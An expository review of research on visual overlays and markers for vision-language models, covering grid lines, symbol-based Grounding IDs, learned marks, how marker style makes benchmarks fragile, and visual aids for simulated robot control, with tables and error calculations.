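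Vision-language models that can describe complex photographs still fail at counting, localization and simple visual analogies. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) attributes these failures to the same cause as the errors people make when they see a crowded scene only at a glance. People make fewer of these errors when they have time to attend to one object after another. If this explanation is right, an overlay might help by getting the model to deal with a few objects at a time, even if the overlay doesn't include positions the model can read off.

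### Three lines and an instruction

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, tested this idea with a simple overlay. They used software to draw the same three evenly spaced horizontal lines across every image and number the resulting strips from 1 to 4. They prompted the model to scan the image in order, using the lines.

The researchers used four tasks. In visual search, the model had to say whether a scene contained, for example, a green L among red Ls and green Ts, where neither the colour nor the letter is enough by itself. Half of the scenes contained the target. If a is the accuracy on those scenes and b the accuracy on the rest, the score is the harmonic mean

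2ab / (a + b)

so a model that always answers "no" scores 0. The other tasks were counting 10 to 20 objects, describing every object by colour and shape, and choosing the direction of one object from another. The description score is an error count, with one point for each object that has only its colour or only its shape right and two for each missing object. Invented objects cost nothing.

The table shows each model's score on the plain image, then with the lines and the instruction. Flat scenes are computer-drawn two-dimensional pictures.

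| Model | Search, flat scenes (0 to 1) | Counting, flat scenes (%) | Counting, photographs (%) | Direction, flat scenes (%) | Direction, photographs (%) | Description errors, flat scenes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 → 0.73 | 12.0 → 38.8 | 29.8 → 35.7 | 43.0 → 52.5 | 69.4 → 77.4 | 1.94 → 1.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.34 → 0.66 | 8.5 → 10.7 | 2.1 → 6.4 | 34.2 → 36.3 | 37.4 → 46.2 | 3.01 → 2.20 |
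| Llama 4 Scout | 0.00 → 0.02 | 6.3 → 19.1 | 29.2 → 31.7 | 29.5 → 27.5 | 58.7 → 66.8 | 3.65 → 4.39 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.30 → 0.40 | 5.8 → 40.8 | 18.9 → 17.3 | 48.5 → 50.0 | 80.1 → 77.0 | 8.12 → 7.39 |

Most scores improved, some greatly, but Llama 4 described scenes less accurately and Qwen did slightly worse on photographs. In their conference slides, Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that fixed lines may interfere with some images.

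Qwen's large gain in counting varies oddly with the number of objects. With the lines, it was right 45%, 59% and 77% of the time on flat scenes with 12, 16 and 20 objects, but only 41%, 13% and 10% on scenes with 10, 14 and 18. The first three totals are multiples of four, the number of strips in the image. A model that roughly estimated the total and assigned the same number to every strip would produce this pattern without counting anything. Qwen's results on three-dimensional scenes and GPT-4o's results don't show the pattern, so such estimating can explain only part of the gains.

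The tasks also don't isolate binding. A model can miscount circles by missing one or counting one twice, without mixing up colours and shapes. Better scores could therefore come from better binding or from working through the picture in a more orderly way.

### Lines without words, and words without lines

Izadi and colleagues conclude that changing the image is essential and that text instructions are not enough. Their own comparisons partly support this. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step about the plain image raised its search score on flat scenes from 0.50 to 0.67, about three quarters of the improvement from the lines. It also raised counting accuracy from 12% to 25%, about half of the improvement from the lines. On three-dimensional scenes, however, it cut counting accuracy from 15% to 5%, while the lines raised it to 31%.

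Another experiment varied the design of the overlay, again with GPT-4o and flat scenes. Counting accuracy was 16.9% with the plain image, 19.1% with lines but no strip numbers, and 31.6% with lines and numbers, so the numbers helped much more than the lines. For search, almost any division of the image helped. The score was 0.48 on plain images, 0.70 with unnumbered lines, 0.72 with a grid and 0.76 with columns. A grid made descriptions worse, raising the error from 1.81 to 2.43.

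In the most direct test of words without lines, researchers told GPT-4o to imagine the plain image divided into four equal horizontal sections and list the objects in each. It did worse than when the lines were drawn on the image. But the researchers assigned each object to a row, and an object near a boundary is easier to assign when the boundary is visible, so part of the advantage may come from the lines showing the model where the rows end.

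### A label inside each object

In *Uncovering Grounding IDs*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) studied what such overlays do inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They replaced the strip numbers with the symbols &, #, $ and @, which have no natural order, and used the same symbols in the prompt. The model had to answer row by row, with each row under its symbol.

They hypothesized that the model attaches a hidden identifier, which they call a Grounding ID, to everything in a row. The identifier would be part of the vectors that represent the row's objects and the words describing them, rather than a separate word or token. It would help the model match the words to the objects.

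Hasani and colleagues first looked for signs of such an identifier in pictures of 15 small objects. When the model wrote about an object, it attended more to that object's row than it did without symbols. In layers 22 to 27, near the end of the model, the vectors for objects also became more similar to the vectors for the words describing them. Finally, the researchers used each image patch's vector to predict one of the four symbols. The prediction was & for patches throughout the & row, including those far from the printed symbol, so information about the symbol had evidently spread along the row.

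These are correlations. The identifier might be present without affecting any answer, so the researchers also changed it and observed what the model said.

### Moving an object's activations

The experiment used 100 simple pictures, each with four rows and a single object per row. The order of the symbols varied at random. Suppose that the first picture has a red circle beside & and a green square beside @, and the second has a blue triangle beside & and a yellow diamond beside @. The researchers ran the model on both pictures and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. They then ran it on the second picture again, with two replacements at every layer:

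1. In place of the blue triangle beside &, they inserted the activations of the green square, which had been beside @.
2. In place of the yellow diamond beside @, they inserted the activations of the red circle, which had been beside &.

They left the activations of the printed symbols and of the prompt alone. Then they asked what was in row @.

After the swap, a model that looked for the object next to @ would answer "red circle", while a model that looked for the object carrying an internal @ label would answer "green square", even though the green square is now next to &. Qwen's answers matched the internal label 98% of the time. Its accuracy was 100% before the swap and 2% afterward, judged by the objects' new positions.

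A memory of the object's old position probably can't explain this, since the order of the symbols differed between pictures. A further test makes that explanation even less likely. The researchers gave the second picture the symbols +, ×, % and !, then asked about row &, which it did not contain, and allowed "none" as an answer. In the cases where the model had correctly said "none" before the swap, it afterward named the object that had come from the & row 86% of the time.

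The identifiers also resemble the symbols. The difference between the model's vectors for & and # pointed in nearly the same direction as the difference between its vectors for objects in & rows and objects in # rows. A Grounding ID therefore seems to be largely a copy of the symbol's representation that spreads to nearby objects, which makes it less abstract than its name suggests.

The swap is much stronger evidence than an attention map, because the researchers changed one part of the computation and the model's answers changed accordingly. It shows that drawn symbols change how this model represents objects and that the model uses this change to answer questions about the symbols, but not that the change helps the model see. Qwen already made no errors on these pictures, and a question about row @ requires the model to connect objects with symbols. To link the identifiers to the gains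 in crowded scenes, researchers would have to remove them there and check whether accuracy falls back to its level on plain images.

### Shorter lists and missed objects

Hasani and colleagues tested crowded scenes by changing the inputs. Qwen had to list 20 objects with the symbols in the prompt, the image, or both. The table gives its precision and recall. The last two columns use these averages to roughly estimate how many objects Qwen found (20 × recall) and how many it listed (found / precision).

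| Symbols | Precision | Recall | Objects found | Objects listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.45 | 9 | 64 |
| Prompt only | 0.29 | 0.57 | 11 | 39 |
| Image only | 0.39 | 0.42 | 8 | 22 |
| Both | 0.65 | 0.59 | 12 | 18 |

With the plain image and prompt, the model seems to have listed some 64 objects in a scene of 20. In an example from Hasani and colleagues, it repeats "blue circle" several times in a row. Adding symbols to both the image and the prompt cut the list to about 18, which accounts for most of the improvement. The number of objects it found rose only from about 9 to 12, and changing the prompt alone produced nearly all of that increase. Drawing on the image mainly stopped the model from listing things that weren't there, perhaps because the rows helped it keep track of its place.

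The position of the symbols also affected the F1 score, which was 0.21 for plain images and 0.62 for symbols with lines. A separate symbol on every object, which is closer to Set-of-Mark prompting, gave only 0.29, and a box around every object gave 0.44.

For photographs, horizontal lines were not enough, so the researchers used a labelled grid. They had models write long captions for 500 COCO photographs and measured how many captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture. With the grid, that share fell from 32.4% to 27.2% for Qwen2.5-VL, from 51.6% to 41.0% for LLaVA-1.5, from 29.2% to 23.2% for GPT-4o and from 44.2% to 37.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of mentioned objects that were absent also fell, from 8.0% to 5.4% for Qwen2.5-VL, so the improvement did not come only from captions mentioning fewer objects.

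The same kind of grid made Qwen worse at POPE's yes-or-no questions. Its accuracy fell by about 4 points on each of three sets of 3,000 questions, too much to be chance. It still rarely reported absent objects, but it recognised only about 73% of the objects that were present, down from 81%. Many of the objects it missed lay across a grid line or filled several cells. LLaVA-1.5 improved slightly on all three sets. An overlay that divides a picture into parts can thus reduce false reports but also make a model miss objects that do not fit into one part.

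Hasani and colleagues also compared their symbols with the numbered lines of the earlier study. In counting, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 29.7% on plain images, 43.3% with numbered lines and 53.0% with symbols. Izadi and colleagues had reported 5.8% for the same model on plain images and 40.8% with lines. The lines therefore added about 14 points in one paper and 35 in the other, although both describe the same set-up. The difference comes mainly from the plain-image scores, which are apparently sensitive to small details of the test.

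### A model that makes its own marks

In the experiments with lines and symbols, software drew the marks for the model. In *Visual Marking as a Native Reasoning Capability for Multimodal LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to produce marks itself. Their system, SelfMark, adds the marks to the model's internal representation of the image, so nothing appears on the picture.

First, the model uses the image and the question to choose a type of mark, such as dots for counting or a path for planning a route, and to predict where it should go. An image of 896 × 896 pixels is represented by a grid of 32 × 32 visual tokens. The model divides each token's area into 4 × 4 cells, 7 pixels on a side, and predicts how much of each cell the mark should cover.

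Next, a small network called the editor turns these predictions into features, which are vectors of the same kind as visual tokens. During training, the researchers drew the correct marks in red on a blank canvas and passed the canvas through the model's own vision encoder. The editor learned to imitate the result by minimising

L = (1/N) ‖M − Z*‖²

where N is the number of tokens, M the editor's output and Z* the encoder's output for the canvas. The editor never receives the image itself.

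In the last step, the model uses the original visual tokens, the question and the marks to answer. The marks don't change those visual tokens, so they can't cover up any detail in the picture.

For questions about small details, the model instead chooses a region, and software crops it from the full-resolution image and encodes it again. This zooming gives the model information it did not have before.

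Liu and colleagues trained a single model, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on four tasks: planning a route around holes on a map, counting objects in photographs, answering questions about small details, and following one curve through a tangle to the lettered box at its other end. They trained a comparison model on the same questions and answers without marks.

### Removing and mirroring the marks

To test whether the answers depended on the marks, the researchers removed the marks after training, flipped them from left to right without changing the image, and replaced them with correct ones. For questions about details, they did the same with the enlarged region. The last two rows of the table show models trained without marks.

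| Condition | Route planning (% solved) | Counting (average error) | Small details, V* test (% correct) | Line tracing (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfMark's own marks | 92.9 | 14.44 | 86.1 | 50.3 |
| Marks removed | 76.8 | 16.74 | 80.3 | 13.0 |
| Marks mirrored | 76.3 | 14.41 | 79.4 | 17.4 |
| Correct marks | 99.1 | 6.35 | 93.9 | 99.8 |
| Trained on locations and answers, no marks | 72.6 | 15.00 | 79.3 | 46.0 |
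| Trained on answers only, no marks | 78.0 | 17.87 | 80.8 | 13.9 |

In the removal test, taking away SelfMark's marks lowers accuracy by 16.1 points in route planning and 37.3 points in line tracing. Without marks, the model did no better at line tracing than guessing, which gives about 15%. Several earlier methods that add hidden "visual thoughts" to a model fail this test, because removing the thoughts or replacing them with uninformative ones barely changes accuracy.

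Mirroring the marks, unlike removing them, tests whether the model merely benefits from having extra tokens to compute with. Mirrored marks match the originals in number and kind but lie in the wrong places, so they would work as well as correct ones if only the extra tokens mattered. In route planning and line tracing they were about as useful as no marks, so the model needs the marks in the right places. A mirrored route would usually lead through the wrong squares, and a model that simply followed it should fail on most maps. SelfMark still solved 76.3% of them with mirrored marks, which suggests that it falls back on the image when the marks don't fit.

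Counting is the exception because a mirrored picture contains the same number of dots. The model evidently uses the number of dots but not their positions. Liu and colleagues point out that adding up the predictions from the first step already gives an estimate of the count, so most of the counting is done before the model reads the result from the dots.

Line tracing is similar. A mark that highlights the whole curve also shows which box it ends at, and with correct marks the model was right 99.8% of the time. In all four illustrated failures, one from each task, the first step had put the marks in the wrong place, and the model answered correctly when given correct ones. The marks therefore work well for carrying a location from one step to the next, but the model still has to find the location first.

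How much a model depends on marks also varies with the images. On an older set of line-tracing questions, a version of SelfMark scored 96.3% with marks and 96.2% without. Of the 210 test images in that set, 206 were redrawn versions of training images, so the model could probably recognise them without tracing the lines.

### What is left on an unmarked image

Removing marks from a model that trained with them can exaggerate their value, because the model has learned to rely on them. In line tracing, removing the marks lowered the score by 37.3 points. But training on answers alone gave 13.9%, and training on the same locations without ever receiving marks gave 46.0%. Learning where the curves run therefore brought 32 of the 36 points that SelfMark gained over answer-only training, and the marks added about 4. In counting, too, location training without marks achieved most of the improvement.

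The result was different for route planning, where location training without marks did worse than training on answers alone and scored 20.3 points below SelfMark. In another version of SelfMark, the editor learned only from whether the final answers were right, with no information about how the encoder represents drawn marks. Replacing its marks with correct ones changed the planning score only from 87.3% to 87.5%, so the model was not using them. This version still beat training on answers alone by 9 points, possibly because SelfMark writes out the squares of its route before giving the moves, while the comparison model gives the moves immediately. Depending on the comparison, the marks added 6 to 20 points.

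When the researchers removed SelfMark's marks, its scores on route planning, small details and line tracing fell to roughly those of the model trained only on answers, though counting remained slightly better. Little of the benefit therefore carries over to answers without marks. This is unsurprising because SelfMark uses one set of trained weights to find locations and another to read the marks and answer the question, so training never required the second set to find locations.

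Numbered lines and symbols don't change the model itself. The hidden labels that Hasani and colleagues found form anew for each image and disappear when the symbols are removed. The swap experiment shows that the lines and symbols change how Qwen2.5-VL processes an image, but the evidence that they improve perception is limited to a few more objects found in crowded scenes.

A stronger model also gains less from marks. When SelfMark used Qwen3.5-9B as its base model, its advantage over training on answers alone shrank from 36 points to 10 in line tracing (82.2% against 71.8%) and from 15 points to 8 in route planning.

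Training can reduce binding errors without any drawing. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) describes models that learned to point in text, handling objects one at a time as people do when they look closely at a scene. In experiments with Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and LLaVA-1.5, this training eliminated binding errors and helped the models with kinds of images they had not trained on. The model points in its answer, so it can do this with an unmarked photograph.

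## How the colour, size and lettering of a marker change the score

Researchers often rely on taste to choose the colour, size and position of the numbers they overlay on an image, and test only one version. These choices affect scores, sometimes by more than ten percentage points, and the effect differs from model to model.

### The red circle

CLIP, an OpenAI model that predates GPT-4V, scores how well an image matches a sentence but does not write text. *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi, 2023) found that drawing a red circle on a photograph directs CLIP's attention to what is inside it. To match the word "beak" to a spot on a bird, for example, software makes several copies of the photograph, circles a different spot in each, and picks the copy that CLIP scores as the best match for "an image of the beak". This method found the right spot for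 46.5% of body parts, compared with 15.8% when the software cropped the photograph around each spot instead, and 8.2% for guessing.

Other designs worked less well. Averaged over various colours and sizes, circles scored 33.5%, arrows 28.3%, squares 24.1% and crosses 21.5%. Among circles, red averaged 36.4% and yellow, the worst of five colours, 32.4%. Red did best even though it is common in photographs, where a rarer colour such as purple should stand out more. The researchers suggest that people tend to use red circles when they annotate pictures, and that CLIP learned this pattern from pictures on the internet. To check, they ran a classifier over 6 million of CLIP's training images and looked through the 10,000 most likely candidates themselves. They found 70 with drawn marks, about 0.001% of the 6 million.

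The circle also brought unwanted associations. The strongest version of CLIP chose a label such as "criminal" or "thief" for 29.8% of plain images of people cropped from COCO photographs and 47.9% of circled ones. Shtedritski and colleagues suspect that CLIP's training data included circles in police footage and reports of missing people. *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (2026) reports that the colour of printed words alone shifts the sentiment vision-language models find in them, and that the effect is far larger in Qwen2-VL-7B than in the LLaVA models.

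### Sixteen ways to mark the same point

Later researchers used markers to ask questions. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *BLINK*, collected 3,807 questions on 14 visual tasks that people find easy. In the relative depth task, two circled points are labelled A and B, and the model has to say which is closer to the camera. In semantic correspondence, a marker shows a point, such as a cat's left ear, and the model has to choose the matching point on another cat. People answered 95.7% of all the questions correctly and GPT-4V answered 51.3%, while guessing would give 38.1%.

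These markers are part of the question rather than an aid, but the model still has to read them, as it does an overlay. Fu and colleagues examined 140 of GPT-4V's errors and found that in 20% the model had misstated where a circle was. They also tested GPT-4V with red and grey circles in three sizes. It scored higher with red on all three tasks they tested, and the best size depended on the task.

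Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, noticed that BLINK's own markers vary in colour and in where the letter sits. Their default marker was a small red circle with its label above. They drew 16 alternatives, varying the marker's colour, shape and size and the label's size, position and wording. They tested nine models on BLINK and on a larger set of the same two kinds of question. The table shows results for semantic correspondence on the larger set. The first column gives the percentage correct with the default marker, and the others give the change from it in percentage points.

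| Model | Default | Blue circle | Larger circle | Smaller lettering | Larger lettering | Label on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.0 | −2.1 | +1.4 | +1.9 | −0.7 | −1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.8 | −4.0 | +1.5 | +0.6 | −4.8 | −1.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9 | +0.1 | +2.7 | −17.1 | −2.1 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8 | −0.1 | +1.8 | −6.0 | −2.9 | −2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.8 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −5.1 | −4.4 |
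| GPT-4o | 46.4 | −2.1 | +1.4 | −2.6 | −4.2 | −4.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 36.9 | −2.6 | +2.4 | −10.3 | +0.3 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.3 | −1.1 | +0.9 | −7.2 | −1.4 | −3.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.7 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −1.2 | −2.1 | −3.7 |

Lettering mattered more than colour here. Smaller lettering changed scores by an average of 5.3 points, up or down, and blue circles by 1.6. Smaller lettering dropped Llama 4 Scout from third place to sixth but slightly helped both Gemini models. Some models probably could no longer read the letters and so could not tell which point was which, a failure that has little to do with recognising a cat's ear.

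No style was best or worst for every model, but moving the label to the right lowered all nine scores, and a larger circle raised eight of them slightly. On relative depth, too, the marker's size and the position of its label generally mattered more than its colour or shape. Even so, Llama 4 Scout led Gemini 2.5 Flash on that task with the default red marker and fell behind it when the marker was blue. Across all their tests, the researchers saw scores on the same questions differ by up to 21 points.

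### A ranking that turns on one photograph

Feng and colleagues also showed how to rig a ranking by choosing the marker, using the example of InternVL3-8B, a small open model, on BLINK's relative depth questions. All the scores are multiples of 1/85, so the test evidently used 85 photographs. The table converts the scores into numbers of correct answers, with each model's rank in brackets.

| Model | Default | Square markers | Larger lettering |
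|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 76 (1) | 77 (1) | 73 (1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66 (2) | 65 (5) | 69 (2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66 (2) | 72 (2) | 65 (5) |
| InternVL3-8B | 65 (4) | 54 (8) | 66 (3) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65 (4) | 66 (3) | 66 (3) |
| GPT-4.1 | 64 (6) | 66 (3) | 61 (7) |
| GPT-4o | 61 (7) | 64 (6) | 62 (6) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60 (8) | 57 (7) | 60 (8) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45 (9) | 47 (9) | 42 (9) |

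Square markers dropped InternVL3 from fourth place to eighth, and larger lettering lifted it to third, above Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's introduction attributes the rise to the squares, but the scores show the opposite. The rise was also small, since InternVL3 got only one more photograph right and Gemini one fewer.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for judging such differences. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

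SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With the default marker, InternVL3 was correct on 65 of 85 photographs, so p is 0.765 and the standard error is 4.6 percentage points, or about four photographs. With the other scores unchanged, four more correct answers would have put InternVL3 in second place and four fewer in sixth. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 67.5% to 85.5%, and seven of the nine models scored within it. Most of the order between second place and eighth could therefore be due to chance in which photographs were selected.

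The fall with square markers is larger, at 11 photographs or 12.9 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of photographs, the standard error of the difference would be

√(SE₁² + SE₂²) = √(4.6² + 5.2²) ≈ 7.0 points

The 95% interval would be 12.9 ± 13.6 points, which includes zero. But both scores come from the same photographs, so an easy photograph is easy in both conditions and most of this variation cancels out. Only photographs on which the answer changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, contribute to the difference. If there are b of the first kind and c of the second, the paired standard error is approximately

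√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose InternVL3 lost 16 photographs and gained 5. The standard error is then 5.2 points and the interval is 12.9 ± 10.2, which excludes zero, so the same 11-photograph fall is now reasonably good evidence that squares hurt this model. Even with pairing, the rise to third place is not evidence of a real difference, because it reflects a net gain of only one photograph. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends averaging several answers to each question, which removes some of the randomness in the model's replies.

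Feng and colleagues compared markers by repeatedly drawing random samples of the questions, calculating the difference between two markers on each sample, and checking whether the middle 95% of the differences included zero. On the larger question set, every model had at least one marker style that differed significantly from the default. But if none of the 16 styles had any real effect and the comparisons were independent, a model would still have a 56% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) of at least one significant result. Llama's 17-point fall is far too large to be due to chance, but many of the changes of one or two points may be.

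### Small samples and compressed images

To test the effect of question choice alone, the researchers kept the marker the same and drew 1,000 random sets of 100 questions from their larger collection. The models' ranking changed considerably from set to set. Scores on MME, a general benchmark without markers, varied less. This is partly because models score much higher on general benchmarks, and scores near 100% vary less by chance. With 100 questions, the standard error is 5 points for a model that is right half the time and 3 points for one that is right 90% of the time.

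The team found another source of variation by accident. They recall in their blog post, *Visually Prompted Tasks are Fragile*, that they got different results from one another on the same test, even with the models' randomness turned off. Their machines differed in low-level numerical software and in how strongly they compressed images as JPEG files. When the team varied only the compression, at levels where people can hardly see a difference, the ranking of models on BLINK's relative depth task shifted noticeably. On MME, only one pair of models changed places.

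This could mean that compression damages the fine detail around a marker, but when six models are within five photographs of one another, a few changed answers will reorder them whatever the cause. According to the blog post, the rankings change much less on larger sets. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested 11 models on two general benchmarks and found that even severe compression often did little harm, whereas mild geometric distortion could lower scores by up to 34 points.

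Feng and colleagues released VPBench as a replacement. It covers the same two tasks as the BLINK sets they used, with about ten times as many questions, and includes all the marker styles. They ask other benchmark developers to publish unmarked images with marker coordinates, so that anyone can redraw the markers, and to report averages over several styles. They would call models tied when their confidence intervals overlap substantially.

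### One model, one style, one task

A gain measured with a single marker style is established only for that model with that style. Marker style can change which model appears to have better vision, just as the choice between pixel and normalized coordinates reversed the ranking of two Qwen models.

*VP-Bench* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a different benchmark despite its name, tested how well 28 models recognise markers, using eight shapes in 355 styles. The models had to, for instance, count the markers in an image or identify the object that one of them indicated. They averaged 87.5% with boxes and 67.2% with dots. A model can also score poorly with a shape because the prompt doesn't explain it. InternVL3-78B scored 51% with filled-in regions, but 80% when the prompt described what such a region looks like and what it indicates.

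The best marker style for a model may change from one task to the next. GPT-4o recognised small, round, blue number tags best. Xu and colleagues compared these tags with styles picked at random from those that had worked best across models. With the blue tags, GPT-4o's accuracy was 6 points higher on medical images but 11 points lower on street scenes.

The effect of lettering also depends on what else is on the image. *VeriWorld* (2026) tested 12 models on identifying objects in three-dimensional scenes. Readable labels helped nine of the models when the image had nine boxes, perhaps because a label lets a model name the box it means, but hurt nine of them when it had only one. With one box there was nothing to tell apart, so the label may only have interfered, much as a badly placed number led GPT-4V to confuse a person with a backpack. *Panoramic Affordance Prediction* (2026) reports that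 tinting the cells of a grid, instead of drawing lines between them, also made a model worse at outlining the right region, and that stronger tints did more harm.

### Gains that survive a change of style

A large gain may still hold up when the marker's style changes, as it did for the red circle. On the bird photographs, circles in each of the five colours averaged between 32% and 36%, at least twice the 15.8% from cropping. The advantage over cropping therefore doesn't depend on red, although it does depend on shape, since crosses averaged only 21.5%.

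Rankings can also stay the same when the marker's colour changes. *SciFigBench* (2026), a test on diagrams from scientific papers, used boxes in three colour schemes. The scores changed with the colours, but the order of the three models did not. All three scored higher with green and purple boxes than with red and blue ones, even though the red and blue boxes stood out more from the diagrams. With only three models, however, the ranking had few chances to change.

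The 21-point spread that Feng and colleagues found is a rough guide to how much a marker's style might matter in other overlays, though it comes from different tasks. Set-of-Mark's number labels raised GPT-4V's score on RefCOCOg by 61 points, and Mark-Grid raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on screenshots by 83, so a different colour or font would be unlikely to erase either gain. But numbered boxes raised GPT-4V's success rate on VisualWebArena by little more than a point, and thicker borders or smaller digits might have changed the result by as much.

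## Crosshair, depth map, cursor and compass on Anthropic's robots

When a model is steering a robot, misreading a marker can cause a missed grasp or a collision rather than just a wrong answer. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether visual aids help general-purpose models steer a robot dog and a robot arm. The aids were overlays on a camera picture, a different camera view, a line of text, and a pointer that the model could move over the picture.

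### Eleven tasks for a simulated dog

The dog was a simulated Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. The model set speeds for walking forward, stepping sideways and turning, and a separate pretrained program worked out the leg movements. From time to time, the model received a picture from the dog's forward-facing camera. The table lists the tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
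| Find the X | Walk to a table 25 feet (7.6 m) away that has a large blue X on it |
| Visual search | Find a red sphere behind obstacles in a walled area of 12 × 12 m |
| Colour sequence | Visit coloured circles in a given order |
| Return home | Follow coloured markers to a goal, then walk back after the markers vanish |
| Maze | Get through a maze with only the forward camera |
| Invisible walls | Reach a visible goal although invisible walls block the direct path |
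| Obstacle course | Pass through gaps of different widths in a series of walls |
| One-shot course | Plan every command in advance from a map, with no camera |
| Drift detection | Patrol four points while the software secretly distorts the commands |
| Turn correction | Notice from the picture that a turn was incomplete, and finish it |
| Explore and report | Roam an area, then answer questions about its layout from memory |

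The researchers scored each task on success or partial progress and combined the results into a composite score from 0 to 100. Without aids, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 38 to 40. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model on these tasks, scored between 40 and 54, depending on how much reasoning its settings allowed.

Berman and colleagues then compared the plain forward view with five alternatives. The first added a green crosshair at the centre of the picture, and the second added a semi-transparent heatmap whose colours showed distance. The third replaced the forward view with a third-person view from behind and above the dog. The fourth added a compass, which was a line of text beside each picture that gave the dog's heading in degrees. The fifth combined all four aids. Each model had 100 trials in each condition, or about nine per task.

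### A heading in degrees

The compass raised the composite score in every configuration tested and clearly beat the other individual aids. The crosshair and the heatmap made little difference, although the heatmap slightly lowered the scores of the stronger models. The third-person camera lowered Opus 4.6's score by 3.6 points but raised Opus 4.7's by 5.8 and Mythos Preview's by 10.7.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. With 100 pass-or-fail trials in each condition, the difference between two scores near 50 would have a standard error of about 7 points. The true error is probably smaller, because some tasks give partial credit and both conditions use the same eleven tasks. Still, Opus 4.6's loss is too small to mean much, and Mythos Preview's gain suggests the crosshair helps but is not conclusive. The crosshair could also have had a real effect of a few points, too small to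 detect in 100 trials.

The third-person camera helped on tasks where the model had to track its own position over time, such as colour sequence and drift detection. It mostly hurt performance on turn correction, which depends on the dog's forward view, although Mythos Preview improved there too.

The compass helps with position in a different way, by supplying a number that the model would otherwise have to estimate from pictures. Suppose that the model orders a 90° turn and the heading changes from 10° to 80°. The dog has turned 70°, so it needs another 20°, and the model can work this out without looking at the picture. On the way home, if the model believes that the dog turned 90° when it really turned 80°, then after 6 metres the dog will be off course by

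2 × 6 × sin 5° ≈ 1.05 metres

A compass reveals the error before the dog sets off, though it does not measure how far the dog has walked.

The compass gave the models the dog's exact heading from the simulator, so they didn't have to judge it from the picture, and the higher score is no evidence that they saw any better. The compass was the most effective single aid for the dog, but it wasn't drawn on the image. The combined condition included the compass, so it can't show that the drawings added anything.

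Berman and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in these tasks is keeping track of where the robot is. Extra reasoning rarely made up for that difficulty. The scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 varied by 4 points or less across most reasoning settings, and only Mythos Preview gained as much from more reasoning as from an aid.

### A cursor for the robot arm

The arm, also simulated, worked in kitchen scenes adapted from LIBERO, a standard collection of tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. After each movement, the model received images of the scene and readings from force sensors in the gripper. It never received the objects' coordinates. It answered with seven numbers that set the gripper's next movement. The best model, again Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of 200 trials.

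The researchers tested three aids on ten of the tasks, with five trials per task, so each model had 50 trials with each aid. The aids were a depth map, a segmentation overlay with labels, and a cursor. The cursor was a small red X on the image from a camera on the gripper. The model could move the X and query which object was under it and how far away that point was.

The depth map and the segmentation overlay made little difference. The cursor helped every model a great deal, raising Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% (3 of 50 trials) to 32% (16 of 50). Treating the two sets of trials as separate samples gives a gain of 26 ± 15 percentage points at 95% confidence, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

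Distance matters to a gripper because a point in a picture fixes only a direction. If an object is u pixels to one side of the picture's centre and z metres ahead of the camera, its sideways distance x is

x = uz/f

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. A picture 640 pixels wide with a field of view of 90° has an f of 320. In such a picture, a handle 32 pixels to the right of the centre is 3 centimetres to the right if it is 30 centimetres ahead, but 6 centimetres to the right if it is 60 centimetres ahead. A model that misjudges z will send the gripper to the wrong place even if it has found the handle perfectly in the picture.

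The depth map also contains distances, and the labelled segmentation contains object names, so the cursor's advantage probably lies in how it presents this information. To use a depth map, a model has to find the right spot and convert its colour or brightness into a distance. Berman and colleagues suspect that this signal is too diffuse to help reliably. The cursor gives one name and one distance for a point the model has chosen. Similarly, GPT-4V chose the right button on web pages more often from a text list than from numbered boxes.

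The cursor also lets the model check whether it has located an object correctly. If it puts the X on what it takes for the plate and the reply is "stove", it can move the X and ask again. The model still has to find the plate, but it can use the replies to correct a bad first guess, which it can't do with a fixed crosshair.

The experiment doesn't show how much each of these features contributed. The setting that turns on the cursor also turns on the gripper camera, so if the other conditions lacked that view, some of the gain may come from it. Testing a cursor that gave no readings would show what the moving mark does by itself, and testing one that gave false distances would show how much the model relies on the readings. In a simulator, software can look up the object at any pixel, but on a real arm the cursor would be only as reliable as its depth sensor and recognition program.

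In another test, the researchers replaced the pictures with written descriptions by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models they tested at answering questions about images. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, so they had trouble getting the same information from the pictures. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse with the descriptions, and Gemini's own performance dropped more. The newer models evidently got details from the pictures that the descriptions left out. They still benefited greatly from the cursor, so they probably still had trouble judging precise positions after they had become better at recognizing scenes in general.

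### Two walks with a crosshair

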